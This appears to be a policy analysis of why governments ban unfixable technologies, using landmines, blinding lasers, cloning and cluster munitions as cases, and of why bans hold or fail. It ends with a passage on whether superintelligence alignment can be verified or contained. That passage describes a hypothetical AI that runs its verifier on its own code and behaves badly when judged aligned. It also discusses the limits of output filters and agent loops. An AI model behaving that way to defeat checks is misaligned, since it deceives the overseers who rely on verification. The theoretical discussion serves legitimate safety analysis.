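A problem can reach the agenda without a solution. *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process* summarises Kingdon as requiring only two of the three streams at that stage, so a shocking event and a receptive government may be enough. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, reviews later research that separates an "agenda window" from a "decision window", in which coalitions and vetoes determine whether a proposal becomes policy. The two-stream requirement explains only how an unfixable technology gets attention, not why governments went on to adopt the bans.

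### The ban as the solution

The rest of the puzzle comes from confusing a harmful technology with the problem it causes. A technology is unfixable if nobody can remove the harm and keep the technology. The problem is still solvable if governments have a course of action that they believe would end the harm and whose drawbacks they are willing to accept, and giving up the technology may be one. When experts ruled out goggles and surgery, they eliminated the alternatives to a ban, but governments could still choose the ban itself.

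The laser ban fits Kingdon's account closely. Sweden, Switzerland and the ICRC had a proposal ready to add to the agenda when France requested a conference on mines. Mines Action Canada believes that many of the major military powers could accept the ban because its supporters agreed to limit it to weapons used against people, a kind of revision Kingdon called "softening".

Banning mines did not require new technology either, and Austria circulated a full draft within weeks of Canada's invitation. Banning reproductive cloning was even easier, because hardly anyone wanted to use it and no army or industry depended on it.

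The failure of the UN cloning convention supports this explanation better than any of the successful bans do. The technology was as unfixable during those negotiations as in the countries that passed national bans. But governments disagreed about research cloning, so the UN had no ban that enough of them could accept.

The evidence about self-destructing mines changed little in the 16 months between the CCW rules that relied on them and the Oslo conference that rejected them, but the negotiations had moved to a forum where no single government could block a ban. Signé uses the term "venue shopping" for the general tactic of taking an issue to whichever institution is likely to be most sympathetic. The Oslo rule that only states already committed to a ban could vote is a clear example of another tactic in the same review, controlling who takes part in order to neutralise opponents.

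Expert judgements probably had most influence over the choice of remedy. Kingdon thought presidents, legislators and other prominent people do most to set the agenda, while specialists have more influence over the alternatives that governments consider. This matches what happened in Oslo, where delegates rejected Australia's exemption for mines that harmed only combatants, partly because they believed no such mine existed. By then mines had been on the agenda for more than four years. The belief that no fix existed helped to produce a total ban where governments might otherwise have adopted a partial one.

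This explanation can become circular, since anybody can call a ban workable once governments have adopted it. Signé notes a long-running doubt about whether Kingdon's framework makes falsifiable predictions or only describes events afterwards. The doubt is reasonable. For example, in May 1996 most diplomats thought a total ban on mines was out of reach, so an analyst applying Kingdon's criteria then would probably have rated its political prospects as poor. Cairney and Zahariadis, who want to make the framework more precise, concede that few studies inspired by it stay faithful to Kingdon's original concepts. The comparison between national cloning bans and the failed convention is less open to the charge of circularity, because governments stated their objections to each draft before they voted.

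### Victims and stigma

The political scientist Richard Price's explanation of the mine ban hardly depends on technical fixes. In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), he argues that a network of campaigners taught governments to see the mine differently. The campaigners collected casualty figures and used what Price calls "grafting", connecting the new cause to rules people already accepted, such as the duty to spare civilians. They also pressed governments to justify the weapon in public, which put the burden of argument on those who wanted to keep it.

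The ICRC's own account supports much of this. Maresca and Maslen write in *The Banning of Anti-Personnel Landmines* that its public campaign, launched in 1995, concentrated on "stigmatizing anti-personnel mines in the public conscience". The ICRC had condemned weapons before, but never on this scale. Its delegations in mined countries received hundreds of journalists, film crews and officials. Media companies gave it free advertising space worth more than $3 million that could reach over 700 million people.

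Visible victims cannot explain the other two bans, because no army had used blinding lasers on a large scale and nobody had cloned a child. Stigma explains them better. The ICRC illustrated its laser campaign with soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, which is almost exactly what Price means by grafting. Opponents of cloning could draw on older fears about manufacturing people.

Failed fixes could have played a role even if Price's explanation is right. A mine that destroys itself 99.99% of the time in tests may satisfy officials who regard mines as ordinary equipment. Once campaigners have made the weapon shameful, its defenders have to prove that the self-destruct mechanism works in war, and a few hundred duds can discredit it. Whether a fix is credible therefore depends partly on how much stigma the technology already carries, so it is hard to say how much of the mine ban was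 due to evidence about reliability and how much to revulsion.

### Which causes the large organisations adopt

In *Lost Causes* (2014), Charli Carpenter asks why campaigners take up some harms in the first place and leave others alone. She argues that a few well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers. If the ICRC or Human Rights Watch adopts a cause, smaller groups and sympathetic governments tend to treat it as serious, and if they decline it, the cause usually stays obscure. Their decisions depend on the merits of the issue, but also on their mandates, their relations with other organisations and whether they think the campaign can succeed.

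Blinding lasers fit this well, since Sweden's proposals met indifference until the ICRC took up the cause. So do autonomous weapons, one of Carpenter's own cases. A small group of academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 but struggled to interest the main disarmament organisations. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban. A coalition launched its campaign the following April, and the CCW's member states agreed in November 2013 to hold talks.

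The lack of a fix may have helped put these bans on the agenda by influencing these choices. The ICRC's surgeons knew how badly mines injure legs, and its consultants had told it that nobody could repair a burnt retina. Findings like these could persuade a medical organisation to adopt a cause even if they never persuaded a defence ministry. But the support of gatekeepers is not enough to win a treaty, as the campaign against autonomous weapons has had the support of both organisations for years and still has none.

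### What governments would lose

A more sceptical explanation is that governments ban weapons they can do without. The American decisions to give up blinding lasers and keep anti-personnel mines are a useful test of this, because the same government made both within about two years. Reliability may have contributed, since the Pentagon thought it had a working fix for mines. But it is hard to imagine its commanders giving up a weapon they considered vital in Korea because a few more of the mines were duds.

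Mines Action Canada maintains that negotiators in the laser talks put military considerations aside because the humanitarian ones were overwhelming. But the ban's limits protect militarily useful lasers, which suggests that military considerations had a large influence on the text.

A weapon's value also depends on who else will have it. Human Rights Watch quotes a prediction, from a report of the ICRC's 1991 expert meeting, that rich countries would keep their monopoly on laser weapons for "at most up to 20 or 30 years". Human Rights Watch says this prospect helped persuade armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the weapons.

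Low military utility explains which governments accept a ban better than it explains why anybody proposes one, because armies routinely discard ineffective weapons without a treaty. This explanation also has to account for the many countries that had used mines for decades and still joined the Ottawa Convention. Some may have changed their minds about the weapon's value, and others may have decided that a real but modest advantage was not worth the stigma.

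### Diana and other accidents

Landmines were already on the agenda when Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through a minefield in Angola in January 1997. Canada had invited governments to sign a treaty three months earlier, and 97 of them had endorsed a comprehensive ban by June. Her visit gave the ban enormous publicity. She died on 31 August, the day before the Oslo conference opened, and the coincidence has encouraged a popular belief that she brought about the ban. Her death may have made it more embarrassing to obstruct the conference or to stay away from the signing.

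The visit was at least partly planned, since Maresca and Maslen list it among those that the ICRC's delegations hosted as part of their campaign. Signé cites research by Thomas Birkland which found that a dramatic event's effect on policy depends partly on whether organised groups are ready to use it, and the mine campaign was ready.

Chance played a larger part in the other two cases. The laser ban reached a negotiating conference largely because governments were already meeting about mines, and a Chinese company happened to advertise a blinding weapon a few months earlier. Cloning became urgent because a cloned sheep was born in Scotland. Such accidents fit Kingdon's theory, in which nobody controls when a policy window opens. The lack of a fix can make a ban easier to justify for years without determining when governments will act.

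### Four technologies outside the three cases

Other technologies help to separate the lack of a fix from the availability of an acceptable ban.

| Technology | Fix | Acceptability of a ban | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster munitions | Self-destructing M85 failed in Lebanon in 2006 | Acceptable to many users once it exempted some advanced types | Ban in 2008, without the United States, Russia or China |
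| Ozone-depleting chemicals | None for the chemicals themselves | More acceptable as substitutes appeared | Cuts agreed in 1987, phase-out in 1990 |
| Nuclear weapons | None | Unacceptable to the states that have them | Ban in 2017, without any nuclear-armed state |
| Autonomous weapons | Disputed | Unacceptable so far to Russia and the United States | CCW talks since 2014, no treaty |

Cluster munitions are the clearest case of a failed fix that helped bring about a ban. These shells, bombs and rockets scatter smaller explosives called bomblets over a wide area, and many fail to explode. The Israeli M85 bomblet had a self-destruct mechanism, and tests suggested that about 1% or fewer would fail. Clearance specialists who examined the ground in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war found that the true rate was closer to 10%. Britain had used the M85 in Iraq and hoped to keep it, but gave it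 up during the final negotiations in Dublin in May 2008. This field evidence was available before governments negotiated the ban, whereas the GAO's comparison of mine duds in Kuwait came years after the Ottawa Convention.

Even so, governments did not reject every fix. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) recounts that governments began the talks with a declaration promising to ban cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians", which left open whether some types might be acceptable. The final treaty exempts a weapon if it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions and each of them weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. A few anti-tank weapons already met these conditions. The M85's failure led governments to set a stricter standard, which engineers can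 still try to meet.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were unfixable in much the same way as blinding lasers. The stability that made them useful also let them reach the upper atmosphere, where they release chlorine that destroys ozone, so no manufacturer could remove the harm and keep the chemical. The problem was solvable because other substances could do the same jobs. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve production of the main CFCs. In 1990, after industry had made rapid progress on replacements, they decided to phase out these CFCs by 2000.

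Regulation, and the prospect of it, also spurred work on the substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its research on them around 1980 and took it up again in 1986, when international controls seemed likely. Edward Parson's history, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), emphasises how much the early limits and the protocol's expert panels sped up the search. A partial restriction can therefore help create the conditions for a full ban, if companies have something else to sell.

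Nuclear weapons have neither a fix nor a ban that the states holding them accept. The ICRC has concluded that no state or relief organisation could adequately help the survivors of a nuclear attack, a conclusion at least as bleak as anything it said about lasers. In July 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty prohibiting the weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. These governments believe that their weapons deter attack, and they fear what a rival might do if it secretly kept some, so they do not see a ban as a solution, however terrible the weapons are.

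### The argument over autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are the most direct test of whether the laser ban can be repeated, because campaigners have deliberately copied it. In its 2015 memorandum for CCW delegates, Human Rights Watch hoped that states would begin negotiating at the end of 2016 and finish within one or two years. It acknowledged that autonomous weapons differ from lasers in many ways, but argued that their revolutionary nature strengthened the case for banning them in advance. It also pointed out that Protocol IV had not held back legitimate laser technology, and expected that a ban on autonomous weapons would not hold back self-driving cars or remotely controlled drones.

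The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof disagreed in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers Is Poor Precedent for a Ban on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015). She compared both technologies with the features that successful weapons bans have tended to share. Blinding lasers had limited military value, armies had other ways to do the same job, and the drafters could define them narrowly. Autonomous weapons offer considerable advantages, and by her definition armed forces were already using some. She concluded that the laser ban gave little reason to expect a ban on autonomous weapons, which is compatible with thinking that they need new rules.

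Some supporters of a ban share her doubts about the comparison. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, by a long-time advocate of one, explains that lasers and mines were fairly easy to define and that investigators could prove their use afterwards. But engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon. The difference between a lethal and a non-lethal robot may be a few lines of code, which an army could remove before an inspection and restore later. Some uses also seem morally attractive because a machine can replace a soldier who might be killed.

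Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer's *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021) is the most systematic comparison of the autonomous weapons campaign with those on blinding lasers, mines and cluster munitions. They argue that campaigners against autonomous weapons reused a strategy that had worked for particular kinds of weapon and did not adapt it enough to autonomy, which is a function that many weapons can have. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), they warned against relying mainly on the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, because better software might weaken it. They preferred the argument that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, which would still apply if the machine made no mistakes.

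Their warning applies to any campaign that depends on the absence of a fix. Human Rights Watch acknowledged in 2015 that some commentators expected engineers to develop autonomous weapons that could comply with the law. It replied that the likely harm was serious enough to justify a ban despite the uncertainty, and also made moral arguments that did not depend on accuracy. By 2020 it had changed its proposal. *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* accepts that blinding lasers are a narrower class and that no single precedent is a complete model. The treaty it outlines would begin with a general duty to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, then prohibit some systems and regulate the rest.

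According to JURIST, campaigners counted 98 states in November 2026 that supported a binding instrument on autonomous weapons or were open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the proposal for one at that month's review conference. The United States preferred voluntary norms, Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons, and the conference ended without a commitment to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the Brazilian ambassador's explanation that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". It also reports that, according to activists, armed drones have already struck targets independently in a few conflicts.

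The pace of technology cannot be the whole explanation. In 1995 the CCW needed the consent of the same two powers and completed a protocol on lasers in under three weeks, after the Pentagon had decided it could do without the weapon. The difference in what the two governments would give up is large enough to explain most of the contrast. Problems of definition and verification also make agreement harder and give reluctant governments respectable reasons to delay.

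### What so few cases can show

Landmines, blinding lasers and cloning are familiar examples because governments banned them, at least in part. Campaigners for a ban nearly always say that there is no other remedy, so anyone who looks only at successful bans will easily connect them with the lack of a fix. A fair test would also include technologies that experts judged unfixable but governments left legal.

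Cigarettes have harmed millions of people, and the fixes that manufacturers offered, filters and low-tar brands, did not make smoking safe. Most governments have nevertheless chosen taxes, warnings and restrictions over prohibition, because so many people smoke and because they expect a ban to be costly and hard to enforce. Cairney and Zahariadis use tobacco to show that people can understand the same product as a source of jobs and tax revenue, a legal choice for adults or the cause of an epidemic.

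The lack of a fix does not guarantee a ban. Nuclear weapons, cigarettes and the UN cloning convention are all counterexamples. The cases cannot establish how much a missing fix raises the chances of a ban, because they are too few and they influenced each other. The laser protocol depended on a conference about mines, the cluster munitions talks copied the Ottawa process, and some of the same organisations campaigned on all three weapons and later on autonomous ones. If one of those organisations had made a different choice in the early 1990s, several of the apparent successes might never have happened.

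It is also unclear whether governments need to believe a technology is unfixable before they will ban it. Many of those that banned blinding lasers would probably have done so even if goggles had worked, and the cluster munitions treaty bans most types but allows a few judged good enough. The cases support the more limited conclusion that convincing governments a fix will fail can remove an alternative to prohibition. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence would still have to persuade the governments that matter most that they can do without it.

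## What makes a ban hold or fail after adoption

A government that gives up a weapon can later decide that it needs it. In 2025 five European states gave notice that they would leave the Ottawa Convention, and Ukraine announced that it would suspend the treaty until its war with Russia ended. The ban on blinding lasers has had no similar withdrawals or suspensions, and nobody has proved that a cloned child exists. The bans differ in how clearly they define what is prohibited, how anyone checks compliance, what members give up and how easily members can leave.

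### When states restrain themselves

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compared attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient rules against poison to modern treaties, and asked why some worked. They count an agreement as a success only if it changes what states do, though they accept that some violate even successful agreements.

In their framework, an agreement is most likely to succeed when states want it and can make it work. Whether they want it depends mostly on the weapon's military value, weighed against its "perceived horribleness", which covers cruel injuries, danger to civilians and the risk of upsetting a political or military balance. Whether they can make it work depends on how clearly they agree on what to give up, whether armies can comply in practice, whether states can see what the others are doing, and how many states have to cooperate.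 Earlier bans on similar weapons also help. All of this can change as a technology becomes more useful or more shameful.

Scharre and Lamberth think fear of retaliation restrains armies at war far more than law does. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate with gas. The Ottawa Convention offers its members little such protection. Russia never joined, so its neighbours accepted the ban on landmines without any Russian restraint in return.

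Scharre and Lamberth drew their framework from the same history it explains, so its fit with older cases is not surprising. Events since 2022 are a better test. They listed the mine ban among those that had largely succeeded, and credited its clarity. The text is still as clear, but five members have left. This is evidence that clarity is not enough to make a ban hold, and it supports their view that military value matters most.

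### A line that is easy to see

Early in the twentieth century, governments tried to allow submarines and bombers while forbidding certain attacks with them. The limits proved impractical in war, and militaries soon ignored them. Complete bans on exploding bullets and poison gas held up better, and Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a simple rule such as "no gas" lets each side know what to expect of the other. But submarines and bombers were also far more valuable than exploding bullets, so a complete ban on them might have failed too.

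The Ottawa Convention's rule is simple, but its definitions are complicated. Russia has used several types of mine in Ukraine, including the MON series, that can be set off either by remote control, which the treaty permits, or by tripwire, which it does not. A photograph of such a mine may therefore not show whether it was used in a way the treaty prohibits.

It is harder to define what a ban covers when the weapon is new. In 1899 governments banned projectiles filled with gas but not gas released from canisters, and Germany later used that loophole. Scharre and Lamberth advise drafters of pre-emptive bans to describe a weapon's purpose, as Protocol IV does, because technical details go out of date. But a weapon's purpose is harder to observe than its hardware. Scharre and Lamberth also doubt that governments could find a clear line for military AI as a whole, although they think limits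 on particular uses are possible.

### What the mine ban achieved

Jody Williams, who shared a Nobel Peace Prize for campaigning against landmines, calls the Ottawa Convention "arguably the most successful disarmament treaty ever" in a foreword for UNODA. The best evidence is the destruction of stockpiles. *Landmine Monitor 2025*, an annual report by ICBL-CMC, the coalition that campaigned for the treaty, reports that 94 states have destroyed all their stocks, more than 55 million mines in total. Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines by well over a decade. Ukraine destroyed about 3.4 million mines and last reported having nearly as many left.

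Production and trade have shrunk as well. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. ICBL-CMC now lists 12 producers, all outside the treaty, and only four of these (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) appear to be actively making or developing mines. There are also signs that companies and individuals in Ukraine, a treaty member, are making them. The only state transfers in the 2025 report are two American deliveries to Ukraine, although Iran has advertised mines for export.

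Government use of landmines has become unusual but has not stopped. Between mid-2024 and October 2025, ICBL-CMC found new use by Russia, Myanmar, Iran, North Korea and Ukraine. Many governments outside the treaty had little reason to lay mines in those years, so their restraint is not all due to the ban. The United States did not join the treaty, and its only known use between 1991 and 2025 was one incident in Afghanistan in 2002. That suggests the stigma had some effect on non-members, though it could also mean that American commanders had little need for mines.

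Clearance has gone more slowly. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that deminers cleared 163 square kilometres in 2025 and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines. In 2014, members set a goal of finishing by 2025, but only five had finished since then.

*Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (Rising, 2026) reports that land mines and other unexploded munitions killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025. About 84% were civilians, and half of those were children. Because the total includes victims of other munitions, it does not measure compliance with the mine ban. Just over half of the casualties were in Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), neither of which belongs to the treaty. Compared with the figures first published for 2024, the worldwide total rose by 650 and Syria's by 587, while Myanmar's fell. Most of the increase therefore came from Syrians returning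 home to contaminated land after the fall of the Assad government, rather than from a collapse of the ban.

### The choice at Bonn

In April 1997, while the landmine treaty was still in draft, 121 states met near Bonn to discuss how to verify it. Velin (1997), in *Verification Issue Cleaves Landmine Ban Supporters*, explains that this was difficult because almost anyone can assemble a mine in a garage from parts with thousands of harmless uses, whereas a nuclear weapons programme needs secure storage and usually a great deal of state support. Canada argued that ordinary inspections would cost millions of dollars and that rewards for cooperation would work better.

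The ICRC wanted as much verification as possible but asked governments not to delay a clear prohibition over it. It pointed out that states had largely respected earlier weapons bans that had no inspectors. Maresca (2009), in *International Meeting of Experts*, records that the ICRC also offered compulsory universal jurisdiction as a means of enforcement, under which states must bring offenders to justice wherever they committed the crime.

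The Bonn meeting settled nothing. Maslen and Herby report that Norway, Sweden and Switzerland warned at the next conference, in Brussels, that detailed verification might put countries off joining. Australia wanted a treaty that every country would join, and suggested that this one might be a "permanent partial solution". Both arguments look reasonable in hindsight, because most of the world joined but 35 states, including the largest military powers, are still outside.

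The final Mine Ban Treaty has neither strict inspections nor compulsory universal jurisdiction. The first draft included such jurisdiction for deliberate acts that caused death or serious injury in war, but later drafts provided only for suitable national measures. The Oslo conference then rejected a Swiss proposal to oblige members to prosecute their own nationals for using mines. More than 50 members still have no adequate national law, according to ICBL-CMC.

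Members instead report their own stocks, minefields and progress to the United Nations within 180 days, and Human Rights Watch notes that they must update the report by 30 April every year. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and the treaty provides for fact-finding missions. Campaigners do much of the independent checking through their Landmine Monitor reports, published since 1999.

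Thailand used the clarification procedure on 24 July 2025, when it wrote to the Secretary-General after three of its soldiers stepped on a mine while patrolling near the Cambodian border. Thailand said the mine was newly laid and of a type its army did not use or stock. Cambodia, also a member, replied publicly that the mines were old and lay on its own territory. A British mine expert judged from photographs that they had been in the ground for a few months at most. Cambodia answered the letter in October. According to Rising, the next Landmine Monitor, in November 2026, still attributed the mines to unconfirmed actors. Inspectors with a right of entry might have examined the site sooner, but they would still have had to prove who laid the mines.

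Stricter verification would have done little about the treaty's larger problems, because they did not involve secret cheating. The five departing states announced their withdrawals and followed the rules. Some of the best evidence of Ukrainian mine use comes from videos that Ukrainian soldiers posted themselves.

### The terms of exit

Austria's first draft would have let a state leave on 90 days' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. Some governments wanted no right to leave, because a state would be most likely to use it during a war, when the rules mattered most. The compromise, quoted in *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention*, lets a state withdraw on six months' notice if it fully explains its reasons to the other members and the UN Security Council. If the state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict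 is over.

This rule stops governments from dropping the ban once fighting starts, but it gives those that expect a war a reason to leave early. Finland's prime minister came close to giving this reason in April 2025, when he said the country faced no immediate military threat and that withdrawing would let it prepare for changes in its security. The exit clause made waiting riskier, though it probably did not create the wish to leave.

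| State | Gave notice | Left | Earlier view of its armed forces | Announced plans to make mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | No current need to leave (December 2024) | No |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Should not leave (January 2024) | No |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Not reported | Yes |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Mines not critical or necessary (2022) | Yes |
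| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Not reported | Yes |

Governments' public support for the treaty did not reliably predict whether they would stay in it. All five states had regularly voted for the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty and condemned Russia's use of mines. In October 2024, Finland joined its Nordic neighbours in a statement reaffirming their commitment to the treaty, less than six months before it announced its exit.

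Ukraine was already at war, so withdrawing from the mine ban treaty would not have freed it from its obligations. Instead, it told the United Nations in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. Its lawmakers relied on a rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that sometimes releases a state after a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine had joined the mine ban after Russia, Britain and the United States promised in 1994 not to use force against it, and Russia broke that promise by invading.

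ICBL-CMC makes a strong argument that war is exactly the situation the treaty was meant to cover, because the treaty forbids mines "under any circumstances" and allows no reservations. Its weaker argument is that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention prevents a state from relying on changed circumstances during an armed conflict. That article only leaves open how the outbreak of hostilities affects a treaty.

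*Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the other members rejected Ukraine's position at their December 2025 meeting, declaring that the convention does not allow suspension. They invited Ukraine, which did not attend, to keep working with them. The members expressed only "regret" over the five withdrawals, and New Zealand and four other states considered this too mild. Many governments sympathised with countries threatened by Russia, and the treaty gave them no penalty to impose. After the five withdrawals and Lebanon's accession, the treaty binds 162 states, down from 166.

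### Whether armies still need mines

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states said that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that they wanted their forces to have "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending NATO's eastern border. Russia has laid at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine since 2022. A government facing that threat can reasonably object to giving up a weapon that its likely enemy uses on a huge scale.

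Their own officers had been less convinced. Latvia's commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said in January 2024 that mines did little against mechanised infantry, added only slightly to other obstacles and had to be watched day and night. Finland reviewed the question before deciding to leave the treaty but did not publish the result. Politics and deterring Russia may have influenced the change more than new evidence about mines did. However, the officers had been judging what was needed at the time, and governments may plan for worse conditions.

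Two officials, Tollefsen and Evans, replied for the ICRC in November 2025. They argue that drones, sensors and precision weapons can now control ground without leaving it contaminated, and that armies have faster ways through a minefield. Border sensors can work all year, even in snow, while floods and frost can move mines or make them fail. Mines can also hurt the side that lays them. In Vietnam, Australian forces laid an 11-kilometre barrier of mines, which killed 55 Australian soldiers and wounded about 250.

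Tollefsen and Evans also cite Russian and Norwegian studies of the first 1,000 days of the war in Ukraine, which contain no significant evidence that anti-personnel mines gave either side a measurable advantage. This is useful but not decisive, because the studies seldom separate anti-personnel from anti-vehicle mines and an advantage could easily have gone unrecorded.

Some soldiers in Ukraine still seem to find the mines useful. ICBL-CMC describes both sides dropping mines from drones. Ukrainian units have used 3D-printed mines and fitted an older type with a microwave motion detector, and Russia has a mine that senses footsteps. These developments make it hard to accept the two officials' claim that the weapon is static and has seen almost no innovation. Their argument about cost is also weak. They compare an American artillery shell full of mines, priced at about $13,500 in today's money,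 with a $2,000 surveillance system. But the shell holds 36 mines, so each costs about $375, and simpler mines cost far less.

Their broader argument is stronger. A mine can be useful to a platoon without being useful enough to justify decades of civilian casualties, and neither the ministers' statement nor the Finnish announcement made a case that mines are that useful. But a government that believes its survival is at risk may not weigh a modest advantage against harm to civilians as the ICRC does. The deputy director of a Ukrainian demining centre told *Le Monde* that "moral considerations have no place when defending oneself".

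### The return of the self-destructing mine

American policy has moved the same way. President Biden restricted the use of mines in 2022 but made an exception in late 2024 by sending some to Ukraine. According to Abramson, defence secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled the 2022 policy in a memo of 2 December 2025. The memo ends geographical limits on mines and lets regional commanders decide when to use "non-persistent" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves. FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, says the new policy also permits production and transfer. The group puts the American stockpile at about three million mines.

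The governments that wrote the Ottawa Convention had already rejected self-destructing mines. Tollefsen and Evans say the old objections still apply because these mines have changed little since the 1980s. They are right that commanders cannot know which mines are still dangerous. But they go too far in saying that a mine stays active whenever its self-destruct mechanism fails, because American types are also disabled when their battery runs down.

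None of these accounts of the American decision mentions new evidence about reliability. The Pentagon never accepted the judgement made at Oslo, so for Washington this is a return to an earlier position. The European ministers reopened the question of whether a ban was worth the military disadvantage, without arguing that self-destruction had made mines safe. A ban can therefore lose support even if nobody finds a better fix, because governments become willing to tolerate more harm.

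### Lasers that only dazzle

Protocol IV has no inspectors, but Scharre and Lamberth judge that it has worked remarkably well. They think it lasts partly because armies may still use dazzlers, which have much the same effect in battle without the lasting injury.

The suspected breaches have mostly involved lasers of uncertain type. In 2018 the United States complained that lasers aimed from near China's base in Djibouti had slightly injured the eyes of two American airmen. In February 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coastguard ship of temporarily blinding sailors on a Philippine vessel. China denied wrongdoing both times. Even if true, the accusations do not establish a breach, because the protocol covers only weapons designed to blind permanently.

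The same exemption that makes the ban easy to keep also makes some violations hard to prove. Dazzlers can blind at close range, so investigators cannot tell from an eye injury whether the laser was designed to blind. Large-scale use would be easier to detect, because army doctors would see many soldiers with similar burns. A secret stockpile might never be discovered, and would not break the protocol anyway. The ban's good record is therefore evidence that armies have not used blinding lasers widely, but much weaker evidence that they have stopped developing them.

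### Cloning claims and edited babies

National bans on cloning depend on police, courts and medical regulators, whose authority usually ends at the border. After Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned baby in December 2002, a Florida lawyer asked a court to appoint a guardian for the child. Clonaid's Brigitte Boisselier testified that the baby was in Israel, and the judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. Neither Clonaid nor Severino Antinori, who also claimed in 2002 that women were pregnant with clones, produced proof. A DNA test could have shown whether a particular child was a clone, but no authority was in a position to order the test.

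The first clear violation of a similar rule became known in November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos in which he had edited a gene, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later. Chinese regulations had forbidden such births since 2003 but carried no specific criminal penalty, and they did not stop him from recruiting couples and carrying out the procedure. The authorities acted after the births became public.

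Enforcement then became much tougher. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, a general offence it could apply even though no specific one existed. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo. A worldwide treaty might have led China to adopt that penalty sooner, but regulators would still have needed another way to find out what a particular clinic was doing.

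He Jiankui's case suggests that a national ban can more easily punish a scientist who wants public credit than find one who stays quiet. It also casts some doubt on how much the cloning bans have achieved. The editing technique he used worked well enough to produce live children with ordinary fertility treatment. Cloning is still far less reliable, so its difficulty may have prevented more births than the law has.

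## Whether superintelligence is a technology without a credible fix

People who want to ban superintelligence usually say that alignment will not work, but they mean different things by this. Some think it is impossible in principle to control such a system. Others think a solution exists but that today's methods will fail once AI becomes much more capable than people. Still others think today's methods help but leave too much risk. Judgements about today's methods could be out of date within a year, unlike a mathematical proof of impossibility, which would settle the matter permanently.

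### What Rice's theorem rules out

The argument for impossibility usually starts from a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. It shows that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has the property.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains how this applies to AI. Suppose somebody wrote a perfect verifier, a program that reads the code of any AI model and reports whether the model will behave acceptably on every input. It would then be possible to write a model that runs the verifier on the model's own code, does something unacceptable if the verifier reports "aligned", and always behaves acceptably if it reports "misaligned". The verifier would be wrong either way, so a perfect one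 cannot exist.

The theorem applies to a program's behaviour, not to facts about its code, such as its length, which are easy to check. Because safety depends on behaviour, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) presents the theorem as a barrier to certifying general AI. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply related reasoning to confinement. To be certain that a superintelligence would do no harm, its guards would have to simulate it on inputs as complex as the state of the world, which is not feasible.

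Melo and colleagues themselves reply that a developer needs a guarantee only for the system it chooses to build. They propose starting from components that have proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. An ordinary neural network takes an input of fixed length and finishes its calculation in a fixed number of steps, so a tester could in principle try every input. But this is impossible in practice, because an input of 300 bits, fewer than 40 characters of text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

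*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) also makes a more practical suggestion, a filter in which a second program judges each output and substitutes a harmless one if it fails. This works if somebody can write a program that recognises harm, but that is a large part of the alignment problem. The preprint also acknowledges that the guarantee can disappear when a model runs in a loop as an agent, because it covers single outputs and not the combined effect of many. The paper proposes limiting the number of steps an agent can take, but this would also limit the usefulness of agents, which are the systems people worry about most.

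Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, is more pessimistic but accepts that these are worst-case results, which do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify. One research programme, Guaranteed Safe AI, would combine a model of the world, a definition of safe behaviour and a verifier to give numerical guarantees. Großmann objects that the guarantees would depend on the accuracy of the world model, which is hard to ensure in a changing environment. This is a serious practical objection, but it does not follow from Rice's theorem, which rules out a universal test for safe AI but not safe AI itself. The theorem applies equally to ordinary software, and engineers still manage to verify particular programs.

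### Yampolskiy's case against control

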